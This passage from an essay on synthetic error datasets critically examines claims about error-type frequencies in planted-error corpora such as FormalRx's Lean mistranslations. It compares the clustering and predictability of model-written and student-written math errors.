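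The training set has 20,000 examples of 11 error types. Chi and Wang reduced the share of types that their rule templates produced too often, but chose not to make the types equally common. Three confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one of the two" still make up 54% of the set. The total variation distance from an even spread is 0.27, so the set is only relatively "balanced". Chi and Wang write that these confusions "arise naturally", but they mean from the templates. They don't compare the confusions with the errors of models or people.

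The method takes some account of context, because the logical rule used at each step limits which types of error can be planted there. It does not account for which steps are hard for a model.

Training on this set improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at finding errors in mathematical solutions, a different kind of reasoning. Its average F1 rose from 4 to 19 out of 100, which is still low. Chi and Wang didn't train a model on a version with natural frequencies, so the gain isn't evidence that balancing helped. Stahlberg and Kumar did compare natural and equal frequencies in grammar correction, and found that they worked about equally well.

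Asking for equal numbers of each error type doesn't guarantee them either. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5 for 20 wrong answers in each of five classes of student error. By their own inspection, 18 of the 100 answers missed the requested class. Ten of those misses were among the 20 answers meant to show "structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem interact. If the misses all produced other classes of error, the finished set could be up to 0.18 away from the requested mix. When GPT-5 checked the answers itself, it found only 8 misses, another sign that a model shouldn't be the only judge of errors it has planted.

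In a larger test, Yang and Li made 540 requests for "knowledge gap" errors, which come from not knowing a term or formula, across several models and prompting methods. In 424 cases, the answer included an admission such as "I'm not sure". Yang and Li counted these as failures because they wanted a definite wrong answer. A dataset built by requesting equal numbers of each error type and then discarding such failures would contain few knowledge gaps.

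The multiplication experiment supports neither side, because its error frequencies were neither natural nor equal. For Qwen2.5, changing them could have solved at most a small part of the problem, since the model already handled planted carry errors almost perfectly.

### Does FormalRx reflect natural patterns?

*FormalRx* makes a stronger claim about frequencies. Its planted errors are faulty translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For example, "some number *k* has this property" might become "every number *k* has this property." Lean accepts both versions, so the change in meaning causes no error message.

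Claude Sonnet 4 planted the errors in 17,825 correct translations. After the team removed those that Lean rejected and those whose type was unclear, 52,521 errors in 28 categories remained. Missing premises are the most common at 13.8%, followed by faulty conclusions at 9.1%. The rarest category, confusion between integrals and derivatives, has 58 examples. According to the paper, this distribution reflects the "natural occurrence patterns" of the categories.

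No measured distribution of natural errors supports this claim, because the published counts cover only the planted ones. The team read about 2,000 faulty translations by people and models to draw up the categories, but the paper doesn't report how many fell into each. In another appendix, the team concedes that the method "necessarily idealizes the distribution of errors that arise in practice".

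The prompt better explains the frequencies, because it told Claude to plant one error for each category that could apply to a statement. Nearly every theorem has a premise that can be removed, while few involve an integral. The counts therefore mostly show how many theorems allow each error, not how often a translator makes it. They also depend on the source of the theorems, more than half of which came from Lean's mathematical library.

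The team could check the claim by labelling its 2,000 natural errors with the same 28 categories. With that many errors, chance alone would produce a total variation distance of at most about 0.05 from the planted distribution.

The paper does test its detector on two sets of natural translation errors, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA. It reports F1 scores, which are hard to compare because about 75% of the translations in the planted test are faulty, against roughly a third in the other two. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from the published scores, removes most of this problem:

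| Detector | Planted errors | ConsistencyCheck | EPLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| After training on planted errors | 83% | 69% | 64% |

Training added 22 percentage points on planted errors, 3 on one natural set and nothing on the other. Part of the 22-point gain may come from the way the team apparently split the data, by shuffling individual examples, which could put the correct version of a theorem in the training set and a faulty version of it in the test set. EPLA also has known mistakes in its labels. Neither natural set has usable labels for the type of error, so we can't tell how much of the gap between planted and natural errors is due to the mix of types.

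In a second result, a detector trained on errors from six simple rules, such as changing a constant, found only 5% of the errors in the *FormalRx* test. The paper calls those test errors "genuine", but Claude planted them, so the comparison involves no natural errors and isn't evidence for realistic planting.

### How tightly errors cluster

Errors in the same category can be nearly identical or have little in common. Suppose two sets each contain 30 errors labeled "misread condition". In the first, 30 students each misread a different condition. In the second, a model misread the same condition 30 times. A critic could learn far more from the first set, even though the category counts are identical.

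Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variety in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems, and 224 answers by seven small language models told to write as students. The paper calls the model answers synthetic, but nobody edited errors into correct solutions, so it compares human errors with something close to natural model errors.

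The team turned each faulty passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance from a model error to its nearest neighbours was 0.114, compared with 0.176 for a student error. The model errors fitted best into 27 tight clusters and the student errors into 6 loose ones.

Some of this pattern comes from the sampling. The 16 student answers to each problem come from 16 different students, while the 16 model answers come from seven models that each answered two or three times. Two attempts by the same model at the same problem are likely to contain similar errors. Without the three Qwen models, the model errors were 15% closer together than the student errors, instead of 35%, although having fewer answers also increases the distances a little. Using one answer per model for each problem would make the comparison fairer.

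Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable each step in the faulty passages was. For each step, they took the highest probability that the language model Qwen3-8B gave to any word fragment in it. This probability averaged 0.33 for model errors and 0.11 for student errors, and two models from other families gave similar results.

In the multiplication experiment, how predictable each error is to the model could reveal the difference that error types don't capture. When a model makes its own error, the wrong step is usually the one it assigned the highest probability, while it would usually assign a low probability to a planted error of the same type. Researchers could measure this by having the critic compute the probability of each erroneous step in both sets.

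But predictable errors aren't always harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were off by at least two points for 29% of the student answers but only 13% of the model answers. Unlike the small models in the multiplication experiment, Gemini was grading other models' work and had a reference solution. An error may be especially hard to notice when the critic would make it too.

Like the entropy of bug types, measures of clustering describe the variety within each set of errors but not whether the two sets overlap. Researchers could instead measure the distance from each natural error to the nearest planted one. This would measure coverage without categories, and it would catch near matches that the digit-for-digit test counts as misses. It still wouldn't show whether the planted error was in a problem that is hard for the model.
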